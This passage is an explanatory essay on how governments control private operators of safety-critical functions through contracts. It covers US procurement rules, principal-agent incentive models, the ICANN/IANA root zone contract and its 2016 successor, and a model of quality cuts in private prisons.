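# Government contracts with private operators of safety-critical functions, and whether they can govern AI evaluation and deployment

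## How a government contract is meant to control a private operator

Governments hire private organisations for some functions whose failure would harm the public. Companies guard prisoners and run nuclear weapons plants under contract. From 2000 to 2016 a Californian non-profit, ICANN, managed the internet's central directory of domain names under a contract with the US government. More recently, governments have made agreements with companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and have begun to arrange outside tests of what those models can do. A contract can impose safety duties only to the extent that the government can describe them and check whether the other party has met them.

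The operator is the private organisation that performs the function. Economists would call the government the principal, the party that delegates a task, and the operator the agent, the party that performs it while having its own interests and better information.

An agency that delegates a function remains responsible for it. An agency head has to explain an escape from a private prison much as she would an escape from a public one, although the company knows far more than she does about what happened. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), which sets purchasing policy for the US executive branch, acknowledged in *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) that contractors "may not be motivated solely by the public interest" and that the management controls that bind federal employees may not apply to them. The contract has to make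 up for any missing controls.

### From statement of work to renewal

A service contract starts from a statement of work, which sets out what the operator must do or achieve. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main US rulebook for government purchasing. Under its *Subpart 37.6*, agencies using contracts that pay for results are to describe the results they require and, as far as practicable, leave the method and number of hours to the operator. For example, a statement of work for answering emergency calls would require that callers reach a trained person quickly, and would let the company decide how many people work each shift.

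The agency can write the work statement itself, or it can publish a shorter list of objectives and let bidders propose the detailed duties, which makes sense when they know the work better than the agency does. The objectives do not become part of the contract, so any objective left out of the work statement is not binding.

Each required result then needs a performance metric, which is a measured quantity with a required level. The FAR calls for measurable standards, such as for quality or timeliness, and a stated method of assessing the operator against them, and any financial incentive must correspond to those standards. For the call centre, the metric might be that staff answer 95 per cent of calls within ten seconds, with a deduction from the monthly payment for each percentage point below that level. The telephone system records speed automatically, but nothing records whether the advice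 was right, so a contract can easily end up with an exact standard for speed and a loose one for advice.

The government's inspection plan, or quality assurance surveillance plan, sets out what officials will check and how often. Bidders may propose a draft. The 2006 *Federal Register* notice revising this part of the FAR notes that the plan is not compulsory. The revision did require contracts to state the method of assessment, so that operators would know how the agency would judge them even without a plan. After the checks, a government official accepts or rejects the work. A contractor may collect the data and recommend a rating, but OFPP reserves the final decision for federal employees.

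Inspection looks at the work as it arrives. An audit goes further, into the operator's records, conduct or results, and someone other than the staff who did the work carries it out. US defence contracting offers a clear example of what happens without one. The Pentagon at first let suppliers simply attest that they met its cybersecurity requirements. As Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, recounts, a 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were missing many of the required controls, some of them very basic. The department then created three grades of assurance:

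- low confidence, where the supplier assesses itself;
- medium confidence, where officials review the supplier's security plans and interview its staff;
- high confidence, where assessors check on site that the supplier has put the plans into practice.

Stronger checks cost more. Schoemaker puts the annual cost at about $14,300 for a company that assesses itself and $37,000 for one that undergoes outside assessment and certification. After suppliers and agencies objected to the burden, the Pentagon cut the number of vendors that would need an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. The audit of nine contractors was too small to estimate the rate of false attestation across the industry, but it showed that a signed promise of compliance is weak evidence of compliance.

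Current US policy favours fewer government audits. A memorandum of 14 September 2026 from the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) directs officials to choose audits and reviews of contractors' business systems according to risk. Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting* (2026) reports that the department is to accept a private accounting firm's certification in place of its own review. The memorandum concerns accounting and pricing, and an accountant's certification of a billing system does not show whether a plant is safe.

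The fee type determines who pays for unexpected costs. Under a fixed-price contract, the operator receives an agreed sum whatever the work costs, so it keeps any savings. Under cost reimbursement, often called cost plus, the government refunds allowable costs and may add a profit margin. Executive Order 14402, the White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), made fixed price the default for federal agencies. According to the order, a fixed price encourages operators to control costs and deliver on time, whereas reimbursement gives them little reason to economise and often goes with poorly defined deliverables.

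A contracting officer, the official authorized to sign for the government, must now justify any other contract type in writing to the head of the agency. The agency head, or a non-career employee acting for her, must also approve such contracts if they exceed $100 million at the Department of War or $10 million at most civilian agencies. Contracts for emergency response or for research and development for major systems do not need this approval.

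This reasoning works better for cost than for safety. An operator on a fixed price profits from every saving, even one that lowers quality without the agency noticing. A deliverable is also sometimes vague because nobody yet knows how to define it, which is presumably why the order exempts research.

An award fee addresses part of this problem. The government pays it on top of the operator's costs and sets the amount after judging the operator's performance. The fee can therefore reflect things that no instrument records, such as how frankly a manager reports faults, though how accurately it does so depends on how well the official knows the site.

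Over several years, the agency's needs will diverge from the statement of work. The standard changes clause lets the contracting officer order changes within the general scope of the contract without the operator's consent, in return for an adjustment of price or schedule. Changes outside that scope require a new agreement.

The government can also end the contract early. If the operator fails to perform, the agency may terminate for default, buy the work elsewhere and charge the operator the extra cost. Termination for convenience requires no fault. The operator recovers its costs and a profit on work already done, but loses the profit it expected on the rest. In June, the Office of Management and Budget announced proposed rules that would relax the checks on these settlements. Agencies have had to coordinate with auditors on every settlement proposal above $2 million, but under the proposed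 rules they would decide which ones need an audit based on risk (OMB, 2026).

Most long service contracts run for a base period followed by options to extend, which only the government may exercise. Declining an option is the least dramatic way to drop an operator, but the threat is credible only if someone else can take over. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) therefore expects an agency to be able to continue critical operations with its own staff or another contractor if the operator defaults.

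The details of these rules are changing because the government is rewriting the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Wiley (2026), in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, reports that eight of 12 planned proposals had been issued by late September, with no date for final rules. Nearly all agencies already buy under interim model text. The chapter on services in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul* keeps the provisions on performance-based contracts but renumbers them.

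### Grants, licences and other arrangements

According to OFPP, an agency uses a procurement contract to buy a product or service for its own direct benefit. A grant supports work that serves a wider public purpose, such as a university's research programme, and gives the agency less say over how the recipient does the work.

A licence permits a company to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as operating a nuclear power station, on conditions set by statute and regulation, without the government buying anything. The difference matters for safety because a company can avoid a contract's terms by declining the business, whereas a licensing law binds every company that wants to carry on the activity.

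An other transaction agreement is a US government agreement outside the standard procurement rules, available to agencies that Congress has authorised to use it. The parties negotiate most of its terms, so the agency cannot count on the usual clauses on audit, changes or termination unless its negotiators include them. Fox Rothschild's *History Doesn't Repeat Itself But It Often Rhymes* (2026) lists these agreements among the non-traditional vehicles that the Trump administration is promoting.

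A regulator can also delegate some of its own powers. For example, an aviation regulator may let engineers at an aircraft manufacturer certify on the regulator's behalf that a design meets the rules. The engineers then exercise public authority over a product, whereas a contractor supplies a service to an agency. In the United States, aviation law authorizes this delegation. An agency could not do this through a contract alone, because OFPP lists the approval of federal licences and inspections among the functions that contractors may not perform.

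### Work that officials may not hand over

The US term for such work is an "inherently governmental function." OFPP uses the definition in a 1998 statute, which covers any function "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. A function qualifies if it meets either of two tests.

One test is based on the nature of the work. Arresting a person, sentencing someone to prison and representing the United States in an intergovernmental body are exercises of sovereign power, however much or little judgement they involve.

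Under the other test, which concerns discretion, a function is inherently governmental if the person performing it commits the government to one of several courses of action without existing policies that set the acceptable range and without meaningful oversight by officials. Contractors may still use judgement in recommending decisions, choosing their techniques and deciding how often to test, if an official can override them.

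An official who only signs off at the end does not meet this test. OFPP warns against contractor work so extensive, or so close to the agency's final product, that it pre-empts the official's decision. To avoid this, the agency needs staff who can evaluate the work independently. The letter gives the example of security in a volatile, high-risk place. If the responsible official cannot foresee what may happen there, and so cannot specify acceptable conduct in advance, the government may have to provide the security itself.

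The list of reserved functions covers much of the contracting process. Only officials may award or terminate contracts, order changes, approve award fees or choose grant recipients. Contractors may do analysis that informs those decisions, but it counts as "closely associated" work and requires closer supervision.

OFPP also defines critical functions as those an agency needs to carry out its mission and keep control of it. Agencies may contract these out if they keep enough in-house expertise to manage the contractors. About 30,000 people signed a form letter asking OFPP to reserve critical functions for federal employees as well, but OFPP kept the narrower rule. Contractors can therefore perform functions that are vital to public safety.

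All of this is policy guidance, and the letter creates no right enforceable in court. Constitutional law does not clearly provide an enforceable limit either. The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of "Inherently Governmental Function" in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* notes that even if a court ruled a function inherently governmental under a constitutional test, the ruling would not necessarily stop the executive branch from contracting it out.

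### What the government cannot see or cannot prove

Economists divide the principal's difficulties into several kinds, and the parts of a contract deal with some better than others.

Hidden action means the principal cannot watch how the agent behaves. A householder at work all day, for example, does not know how carefully the cleaner cleans. Hidden information means the agent knows something the principal does not, as when a mechanic knows whether a customer's car needs a new gearbox. Metrics, inspections and audits are attempts to narrow these gaps.

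A party may see a failure without being able to prove it. A fact is verifiable if a party can prove it to a court or another outside adjudicator. Wedding guests may all agree that the band played without enthusiasm, but the couple would struggle to recover their money on that ground. They could recover it if the band had arrived two hours late. A starting time is therefore much easier to enforce by contract than a level of enthusiasm.

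A contract is incomplete if it leaves some future situations, or some aspects of quality, unspecified. For example, a lease may cover rent and repairs but not the removal of a wall. The right to decide whatever the contract does not settle is called residual control. The landlord normally has this right because she owns the building.

Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, concludes that if hidden action and hidden information were the only problems, it would not matter who owned a prison or an electricity company. The government could write a contract covering everything that could ever be specified, and the owner would have no further power. Ownership matters because real contracts have gaps, and the owner decides anything the contract leaves out. Hart had earlier used the same idea, with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, to compare public and private prisons.

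Unlike an outsider, a government buyer has a share of residual control without ownership, because the changes clause and the right to terminate for convenience let it redirect the work or stop paying for it. These rights give it no say over the operator's other business, or over buildings and software the operator owns.

Incompleteness also affects how much work one contract should cover. Hart compares hiring separate firms to build and run a facility with hiring one firm to do both. A builder that will also run the facility has a reason to spend more on features that lower running costs. Some of these features improve the service and others degrade it. Hart concludes that separate contracts do better when the government can specify the building well but the service badly, and that a combined contract does better in the opposite case. He tentatively suggests that separate contracts suit prisons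 and schools and that a combined contract may suit hospitals. He describes the model as very preliminary.

### How much pay should depend on a measure

Once a metric exists, the government has to decide how much money to attach to it. The standard model owes most to the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. The agent chooses a level of effort e, which the principal cannot see. The principal sees only a measured output x, equal to e plus random noise with variance σ². Pay is

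a + b × x

where a is a fixed sum and b is the amount the agent earns for each unit of measured output. Effort costs the agent ke²/2, so k describes how fast effort becomes costly. The agent also dislikes uncertain pay, to a degree r.

An extra unit of effort earns the agent b and costs it ke, so it stops at e = b/k. Raising b therefore produces more effort. It also makes pay depend more on luck, and the agent will want compensation of rb²σ²/2 for bearing that risk, which the principal has to add to the fixed sum. If a unit of effort is worth 1 to the principal, the two parties together gain

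e − ke²/2 − rb²σ²/2.

Putting b/k in place of e and choosing the b that makes this as large as possible gives

b = 1/(1 + rkσ²).

With a perfect measure, σ² is zero and b is 1, so the agent receives the full value of its effort. If r, k and σ² are all 1, the best b and the resulting effort are both 0.5. If σ² rises to 4, both fall to 0.2. Keeping b at 0.5 would then be a mistake, because the effort would be worth 0.375 after subtracting its cost, while the compensation for risk would be 0.5.

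Many safety measures are noisy in this way because serious accidents are rare. If accidents occur independently, a careful plant that averages one every ten years has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through a given year without one, and a careless plant with twice that rate has about an 82 per cent chance. A large bonus for an accident-free year would therefore go to both in most years. The careful operator would still sometimes lose it through bad luck, and would ask for a higher fixed fee to cover that risk. A weak incentive is better here because the measure is such a poor guide to effort, even though the harm from an accident may be enormous. Better inspection can lower σ² and so justify a stronger incentive, if it is worth its cost.

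A large company with many contracts may worry little about the risk in any one of them. When r is near zero, the formula gives a b near 1 however noisy the measure, so a large operator would bear nearly the full cost of its accidents. But a company can lose no more than it owns, and the worst accidents can cost the public far more than that. The model also assumes that the agent has only one task. If the operator has other duties that nobody measures, a high b can draw effort away from them, so the best b is lower than the formula gives.

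## The internet's root zone: the US contract with ICANN, 2000 to 2016

The US government never paid ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, for running the internet's central directory, so the government could not cut a fee if the work went badly. It relied instead on reports, inspections and its right to give the work to someone else. Most of the work was routine and left a record that outsiders could check, which makes this one of the more favourable cases for governing a critical function by contract.

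### The IANA functions

The contract covered a group of tasks known as the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. A team at the University of Southern California first performed them under a contract with the Pentagon's research agency. In December 1998, as that arrangement neared its end, ICANN took over the university's key staff, intellectual property and computer facilities, according to *Supplies or Services and Prices/Costs*, the text of the 2006 contract from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). From February 2000, ICANN did the work under agreements with the Department of Commerce, and NTIA, which is part of that department, supervised it.

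One function concerns domain names. When someone in Lyon opens a page whose address ends in .fr, her internet provider's computer has to find the machines that hold the directory for .fr. If it has no recent answer stored, it queries one of the internet's root servers, which all hold copies of a small file called the root zone. This file has an entry for each top-level domain, such as .fr or .com. When a registry, the organisation that runs a top-level domain, moves its machines, someone has to change its entry. A wrong entry for .fr could gradually make .fr addresses unreachable as stored answers expired. An entry changed at an attacker's request could send visitors to false sites.

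Another function of the IANA operator is to allocate the numerical addresses that devices use to find each other. It gives large blocks of addresses to regional registries, which pass them on to internet providers. If two regions received the same block, traffic meant for one network could arrive at another. The operator also records protocol parameters, the fixed codes that let software from different makers work together, such as port number 443 for secure web traffic. If engineers assigned one code to two purposes, programs could misread each other's messages.

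Governments, registries, network engineers and users therefore depend on the operator, although it decides very little. *The NTIA IANA Functions Contract 2000*, a summary by the regional number registries (NRO), notes that the communities using each function write the policies for it. NTIA had no defined role in making policy on numbers.

ICANN also could not change the root zone by itself. A mistaken or dishonest change had to get past three organisations. ICANN checked a registry's request and sent it to NTIA, which authorised the change. VeriSign, a company with a separate agreement with the Commerce Department, then edited the file and published it.

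### How the requirements grew

The first contracts required little of ICANN. The 2001 agreement (ICANN, 2001) described each function in a paragraph and estimated the purchase at less than $10,000. It required a progress report every six months and a final report, but it set no deadline for processing requests and had no section on security. The government could inspect the services and terminate the contract for convenience, but the termination clause gave it no right to audit ICANN's records.

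In 2006 NTIA announced that it would award the work to ICANN without competition, according to an archived NTIA page. The new contract was much more specific. Reports became monthly, and ICANN had to write a security plan, appoint a director of security and provide an annual audit report. Officials gained the right to inspect its premises and systems. An appendix set out each step in handling a root zone request. ICANN had three business days to confirm receipt and seven calendar days to tell the requester about missing information. Once a request was complete and confirmed, ICANN had 30 days to finish processing it and send NTIA a recommendation.

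NTIA consulted the public twice in 2011 before seeking bids for a successor contract. NTIA's *Commerce Department Awards Contract for Management of Key Internet Functions to ICANN* lists the new contract's main additions: separation of policy-making from implementation, a company-wide conflict-of-interest policy, more respect for national laws, and further duties to consult and report.

| | 2001 | 2006 | 2012 |
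|---|---|---|---|
| Length | At most 24 months with options | One year, with four one-year options | Three years, with two two-year options |
| Progress reports | Every six months | Monthly | Monthly |
| Service standards | None | Deadlines in the contract | Operator to write them with affected parties |
| Security check | None specified | Annual audit report by the operator | Annual audit by an outside specialist |
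| Conflicts of interest | Standard federal clause | Standard federal clause | Detailed policy, named officer, annual disclosures |
| Handover to a successor | None specified | None specified | Plan due within 18 months |

### The terms of the 2012 contract

NTIA had set out most of the terms in a November 2011 draft, *SA1301-12-RP-IANA Amendment 0001*. The contract it awarded in July 2012 kept the same main clauses in nearly the same order, as the outline in ICANN's *Overview of IANA Functions Contract* shows.

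The government paid the operator nothing. Under the draft, the operator could charge users a fee if the contracting officer approved it and it reflected the cost of the service. In its bid, ICANN (2012) promised to charge users nothing for the life of the contract. The operator had to be American-owned, keep its main operations in the United States and get consent before subcontracting.

The separation clause addressed a concern about ICANN's two roles. ICANN hosts the process that decides which new generic domains, such as .shop, may exist, and under the contract it also checked the requests to add them to the root zone. The draft barred the staff who performed the IANA functions from initiating or advocating policy on them, though they could answer questions. Before recommending a new generic domain, the operator also had to document that ICANN had followed its own procedures, had given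 stakeholders a chance to comment and had supported "the global public interest". An official could check the first two against meeting records, but the third is a matter of opinion, and a court would have trouble deciding whether ICANN had met it.

Country domains raised a similar problem, because two organisations could both claim the right to run a country's domain and the existing rules might not settle the dispute. Under the draft, the operator would then have to consult governments and other affected parties, take national law into account and send NTIA a recommendation. Officials therefore kept residual control where the rules were incomplete.

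NTIA specified a procedure for setting service standards instead of setting numerical targets itself. The operator had six months to develop performance standards for each function with the people who used it. IANA lists nine public consultations between October 2012 and mid-2013, three of them on performance standards. This let people who knew which delays hurt them choose the metrics, so NTIA did not have to guess which delays mattered.

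Every month the operator had to report on its performance against these standards and publish a list of root zone requests. The list had to give the policy behind each change or refusal, so a registry could compare its own treatment with that of others. Customers also gave their views in an annual survey. NTIA inspected reports before publication, which let it catch errors but could also have let it delay awkward news. Under the draft, officials could not unreasonably withhold approval.

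Some security duties were general, such as following best practice, but those for the root's master signing key were much more precise. Computers use this key to confirm that root zone data is genuine, and anyone who stole it could forge entries. At least two people had to be present to activate the equipment holding the key. The staff who audited the key's use could not also control it. The operator had to have procedures for restoring service or replacing the key within 48 hours if a fire or flood disabled the main site or someone compromised the key. An auditor can check most of these points from access logs and test records. An outside specialist had to audit the security provisions every year.

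The draft required a written conflict-of-interest policy with sanctions, a senior officer to enforce it, and annual disclosures by every employee and director. For continuity, the operator needed at least two sites in different parts of the United States and an emergency plan that it tested every year. It also had to plan how to hand over each function to a successor.

The draft closed by barring the operator from altering the root zone itself, changing the policies it applied, or making its service conditional on the requester signing another contract. Without that last rule, ICANN could have delayed a country registry's technical change until the registry accepted an agreement on ICANN's terms.

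### Cancelling the first competition

The 2006 contract and its options ran out in September 2011, and NTIA extended it while preparing the competition. NTIA planned to start the new contract on 1 April 2012, according to the notice reproduced by SAM Daily (2011). But *IANA Functions Contract*, NTIA's chronology of the agreements, records that on 10 March 2012 the department published one notice cancelling the competition and another extending ICANN's existing contract.

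NTIA said publicly that it had received no proposal that met the requirements. *ICANN Falls Short on IANA Contract Requirements*, by the consultancy FairWinds Partners, pointed more specifically to the demand for structural separation between policy and implementation, which was hard for an organisation that did both. That is plausible, but FairWinds had helped to found a group that lobbied for changes to the contract, so it was not neutral.

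NTIA invited bids again on 16 April, with a new start date of 1 October 2012 (SAM Daily, 2012). In July the department awarded the contract to ICANN for three years, with options that could bring it to seven (Intellectual Property Watch, *US Awards Contract For Key Internet Function To ICANN*, 2012). In the slides *IANA Contract Renewal Update*, Harris, an NTIA official, stressed that the winning proposal met the global community's requirements. The statement of work had changed little, so ICANN's proposal apparently changed more than the government's terms did. One visible difference in the terms was that the draft called for annual programme reviews and the award called for monthly ones.

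This looks like a successful use of the threat not to renew, though a threat to replace an operator is much harder for a government to carry out than a threat to refuse the operator's current offer.

Suppose an operator's poor work costs the public an amount L each year compared with what a successor would deliver. A new contract lasts T years, and moving the function costs S, including the risk of an outage during the move. The government gains by replacing the operator only if

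L × T > S.

As a hypothetical example, if an operator's poor work costs $2 million a year and the contract lasts three years, replacing the operator saves $6 million. If the switch costs $10 million, the government will renew the contract despite the poor work, and an operator that knows these figures can ignore the threat of replacement. If better preparation cuts the cost of switching to $5 million, the threat becomes credible even though the operator hasn't changed.

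Several features of the IANA contract made S large or left few candidates to replace ICANN. ICANN had absorbed the original staff and facilities, and the 2006 contract described it as "uniquely positioned" to do the work. A rival had to be American-owned and would receive no money from the government. In its 2012 bid, ICANN could also cite experience and a record that no newcomer could match.

Other clauses reduced S. The operator had to document its procedures and software in a final report, and the work it delivered became government property. ICANN's 2014 successor plan was the most direct attempt to make replacing the operator practical.

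In March 2012, however, NTIA could reject the bids without transferring the root zone. It kept the same operator for another six months, so the main consequence for NTIA was delay. ICANN had much more to lose, even without a fee. Its policies on new domains take effect only when entries are added to the root zone, and if it had lost the contract, it would have had to go through a rival operator to get them added. The episode is good evidence that the government could credibly withhold its approval, but it doesn't show much about whether NTIA would have transferred the root zone to a new operator, because NTIA never had to make that choice.

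The threat also worked because NTIA could check whether a bidder's written proposal offered the structural separation it required. A demand for more careful work would have been harder to use as grounds for refusing a bid.

### Many principals and one operator

ICANN's only formal principal was the US government, but it also had to satisfy foreign governments protective of their country domains, registries that wanted quick changes, engineers who wanted accurate records, and users who mainly wanted the internet to work. The draft statement of work listed all of these groups among the parties with which the operator had to develop a close working relationship.

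Economists call this common agency, meaning that several principals with different aims try to steer one agent. B. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed the problem in general form in "Common Agency" (1986) and found that principals who set their rewards separately often fail to get the effort that would be best for them as a group. Avinash Dixit used the idea in *The Making of Economic Policy* (1996) and in a 1997 article on incentives in public organisations to explain why agencies with many masters tend to have weak incentives.

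The linear pay model gives a simple version, in which n principals all benefit from the same effort. Effort e, its cost k, the agent's risk aversion r and the noise σ² are as before. Principal i values a unit of effort at vᵢ, and these values sum to 1. Each principal separately offers to pay bᵢ per unit of measured output. The agent responds to the total rate, b, by choosing e = b/k.

When one principal sets its rate, it takes the others' rates as given. If the agent expects to earn more from the other principals, this one can offer a smaller fixed sum, so it takes account of their payments. It ignores the benefit they receive from the work. It therefore chooses bᵢ to maximise

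vᵢe + (b − bᵢ)e − ke²/2 − rb²σ²/2.

The first term is its own benefit and the second is what the others pay the agent. The last two are the agent's cost of effort and its compensation for risk. Putting b/k in place of e and solving gives

bᵢ = vᵢ − rkσ²b.

Adding up the rates of all n principals gives b = 1 − nrkσ²b, or

b = 1/(1 + nrkσ²).

The formula for a single principal was the same without the n. If r, k and σ² are all 1, one principal sets a rate of 0.5, two together set 0.33, and four together set 0.2. The total gain to everyone falls from 0.25 with one principal to 0.16 with four. Each of the four offers too little because it has to cover all the extra risk that its own bonus creates but receives only a quarter of the benefit.

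Dixit was mainly interested in principals who want different things. Suppose only the registries value quick changes to names. Then vᵢ in the formula is zero for the other three groups, and each sets a rate of −0.2 on that service. This penalty lets them recover part of the bonus that the registries pay the operator. The registries offer 0.8 and the others subtract 0.6, which leaves the operator with the same weak incentive of 0.2. Dixit's remedy is to stop principals from rewarding or penalising services other than their own, which restores the rate to 0.5 in this example.

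ICANN received no bonus for each correct entry, so for this contract b stands for anything the operator cares about, such as renewal, its budget or its reputation. The model then explains several of the clauses. The operator had to give every function equal priority, could not make service depend on other agreements, and needed approval for any fee. These rules prevented any one group from buying attention at the expense of the rest. NTIA also consulted the groups and combined their demands into one contract, which brought n closer to 1.

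The formula also explains why having so many principals may have done limited harm here. When measurement is exact, the variance σ² is zero and the combined rate b equals 1 for any number of principals. With a variance of 0.01, one principal sets a rate of 0.99 and four set a combined rate of 0.96. The time between a registry's request and its confirmation is a nearly exact measure. Common agency should matter more for disputed country domains, where the parties disagree about what a good decision is.

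### What replaced the government in 2016

In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would hand its role to the internet's users and institutions. It extended the 2012 contract beyond September 2015 while they worked out a replacement. According to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*, the groups concerned with domain names proposed a new legal entity, affiliated with ICANN, to run the functions, and a committee of customers to monitor it. That entity is Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), a Californian non-profit whose sole member is ICANN.

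ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) took effect when the government's contract expired. It keeps many of the old terms, often word for word, including the bar on policy advocacy and the annual outside security audit. ICANN now receives the reports and may inspect premises, as the government did before. NTIA no longer authorises each change to the root zone, and VeriSign now maintains the file under an agreement with ICANN.

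The number registries and the engineers who write internet standards have separate agreements with ICANN, so each group can oversee the service it uses without bargaining over the other services. This arrangement comes close to Dixit's remedy.

The Customer Standing Committee, whose members come mainly from the registries, monitors PTI's work on names. PTI must report to it and try in good faith to resolve the issues it raises. A customer with a complaint goes first to PTI's staff and then to its management, which must inform the committee. If that fails, the customer can turn to ICANN's ombudsman and then to a mediator paid by ICANN. Meanwhile, the committee can examine whether the complaint points to a persistent or systemic problem. If it does, the committee can invoke a remedial procedure agreed in advance with PTI.

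For more serious problems, ICANN's bylaws provide for periodic and special reviews of PTI's performance, which can recommend changing or ending the contract. A separate process can recommend moving the function away from PTI. Once the bodies named in the bylaws have approved such a recommendation, ICANN may change or end the contract without PTI's consent.

NTIA's contract expired unless an official extended it, whereas PTI's contract renews automatically every five years unless ICANN gives at least twelve months' notice. To give that notice, ICANN needs an approved recommendation and a vote of its board. On the original terms, the second renewal was due around the start of October 2026. Automatic renewal protects a critical service from an accidental lapse, but it also forces anyone who wants a new operator to assemble a broad coalition. In the common agency model, each group is tempted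 to leave that effort to the others.

### Service levels set by users

The service levels in PTI's contract came from the SLE working group, which had three members from generic registries and three from country registries. The group compared the standards NTIA and ICANN had agreed on with records of actual transactions before making its recommendations.

The contract divides a request into stages and sets a limit for each. For a routine change to the root zone, PTI must:

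- confirm an online request within 60 seconds, in 95 per cent of cases each month;
- return the results of technical checks within 50 minutes, in 95 per cent of cases;
- finish its own review within five days, in 90 per cent of cases;
- see the change published within 72 hours of finishing that review, in 99 per cent of cases.

The 2006 contract allowed 30 days for processing. PTI has 10 days to review the creation or transfer of a generic domain, and 60 days for a country domain. Its contract also requires every published entry to match the request.

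The time limits depend on how difficult the work is. Automated steps have targets of seconds. When a country domain changes hands, PTI must also write a report, and other bodies may have to examine the case. The contract allows 60 days for that outside examination but leaves the compliance rate blank. It sets no time limit for reviewing non-routine requests, such as removing a domain from service or changing the signing key. The users who wrote the standards evidently did not want to rush the decisions that could do the most damage.

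The registries also chose measures that they could check themselves. PTI collects the data and publishes the monthly reports, but each registry knows when it sent a request and when the change appeared, so PTI could not easily misreport for long without a registry noticing.

If PTI accepted a false request from an impostor and carried it out exactly, the published entry would match the request and PTI would still score 100 per cent for accuracy. PTI protects registries against this by confirming requests with their authorised contacts, but the contract measures how fast PTI completes this check, not how well the check detects fraud.

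Percentage targets are also difficult to apply to small numbers of requests. Under a 95 per cent standard, PTI can miss the time limit once in a month and still comply only if it receives at least 20 requests. In a category with ten requests, a single late one lowers the score to 90 per cent. The contract sensibly imposes no automatic fine, but after any failure PTI must find the root cause and write a plan to prevent a repetition.

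Users have had little reason since 2016 to want another operator. PTI has continued to run the functions, and the first periodic review, which reported in 2021, did not propose replacing it. The most delicate operation of the period was the first replacement of the root's master signing key, which the service levels barely cover. ICANN planned the change for October 2017, postponed it after data suggested that a significant number of network operators were not ready, and completed it in October 2018 without widespread disruption. A contract that penalised every missed date would have given ICANN a reason to go ahead in 2017. The government's draft had required scheduled replacement of the key but left the operators and affected parties to propose the timetable.

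### A contract between ICANN and its own affiliate

Critics can fairly object that ICANN now hires and supervises an organisation that it controls. As PTI's sole member, ICANN can elect a majority of its board. It also provides PTI's staff and money, and has agreed to cover third-party claims against PTI as long as PTI remains its affiliate. If ICANN sued PTI for breach and won, the damages would come from money ICANN had provided. The two can also amend most of the contract by mutual agreement. The registries that depend on PTI's work cannot sue under the contract, because it gives no rights to third parties.

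The contract is therefore weak as a set of promises between two independent parties. A purchasing agency that agreed the same terms with its own subsidiary would have gained little over an internal instruction.

But the arrangement does not depend on ICANN's willingness to sue. The service levels are public, customers can see failures, and the bylaws give groups outside ICANN's management a part in reviews and in any decision to remove PTI. Because PTI is a separate legal entity, the function has its own contract and budget, and a handover plan that PTI must review every year. This should lower the cost of moving the function, the S in the earlier condition. One clause also limits ICANN's power over its customers by requiring PTI to keep serving a registry that is in a contractual dispute with ICANN.

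How well these protections would work in a real conflict is uncertain. Nobody has yet tried to take the function away from PTI, and its good routine service could result from a strong threat of removal or simply from its engineers' pride in their work. The protections would be tested hardest if ICANN's management gained from poor or biased service and too few registries were affected to win support for a review. Oversight of a global resource by a single government had its faults, but NTIA needed no one else's vote when it rejected a bid in 2012.

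## Private prisons: what happens to quality that the contract cannot specify

A government that sends people to a private prison has no records of its own that show whether a guard used more force than necessary or a nurse took a complaint of chest pain seriously, whereas a registry can check its own records to see whether PTI published a change on time. The prison operator pays the guard and the nurse, and under a fixed-price contract it keeps whatever it saves on them. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) analyzes what happens when an operator can save money in ways that lower quality without breaking its contract.

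### A model of savings that the contract does not forbid

In the model, the government signs a long-term contract for a basic service at a fixed price. The prison manager can work on two kinds of change that the contract doesn't mention. Effort e goes into finding savings, such as hiring less experienced guards. It lowers costs by c(e) but reduces quality by b(e). Effort i goes into improving the service, for example by finding a better way to search visitors. It raises quality by β(i), net of the improvement's cost. Each unit of either effort costs the manager 1.

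Both sides can observe these efforts and their effects, but neither could prove them to a court. Once the ideas exist, they bargain over them and split the gain from any agreement equally. The outcome depends on what would happen if they failed to agree. That depends on who has residual control, the right to decide what the contract leaves open.

The total gain from both efforts is

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

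It is largest when one more unit of effort brings in exactly what it costs. Writing c′ for the extra saving from one more unit of effort, and b′ and β′ in the same way, the efficient choice satisfies

c′ − b′ = 1 and β′ = 1.

A private operator has residual control, so it can introduce a saving without asking. It keeps all of c(e), and the government bears all of b(e). The operator could also improve quality without asking, but the government would not have to pay for anything beyond the basic service. The two sides therefore negotiate over the improvement, and the operator gets half its value. It chooses its efforts to maximise c(e) + β(i)/2 − e − i, which gives

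c′ = 1 and β′/2 = 1.

The operator puts too much effort into cutting costs, because it does not bear the resulting harm to quality, and too little into improving quality, because it receives only half the benefit.

A public manager needs the government's permission for either kind of change, so the bargain covers the harm as well as the saving. Her bargaining position is weaker, though. Once colleagues know her ideas, the government could replace her and still carry out some of them. The share of the gains that would be lost without her is λ. She and the government bargain over that share and she gets half of it, so she maximises λ[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)]/2 − e − i. This gives

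λ(c′ − b′)/2 = 1 and λβ′/2 = 1.

She has no reason to save money at the expense of quality, but she also has little reason to look for changes of any kind.

As an example, let c = 4√e, β = 4√i and λ = 0.5, with all amounts in millions of dollars. The table compares a saving that does a lot of harm with one that does less.

| | Effort on savings | Effort on quality | Cost saved | Change in quality | Total surplus |
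|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm b = 3√e** | | | | | |
| Efficient | 0.25 | 4 | 2.0 | +6.5 | 4.3 |
| Private | 4 | 1 | 8.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Public | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.5 | +1.6 | 1.9 |
| **Harm b = √e** | | | | | |
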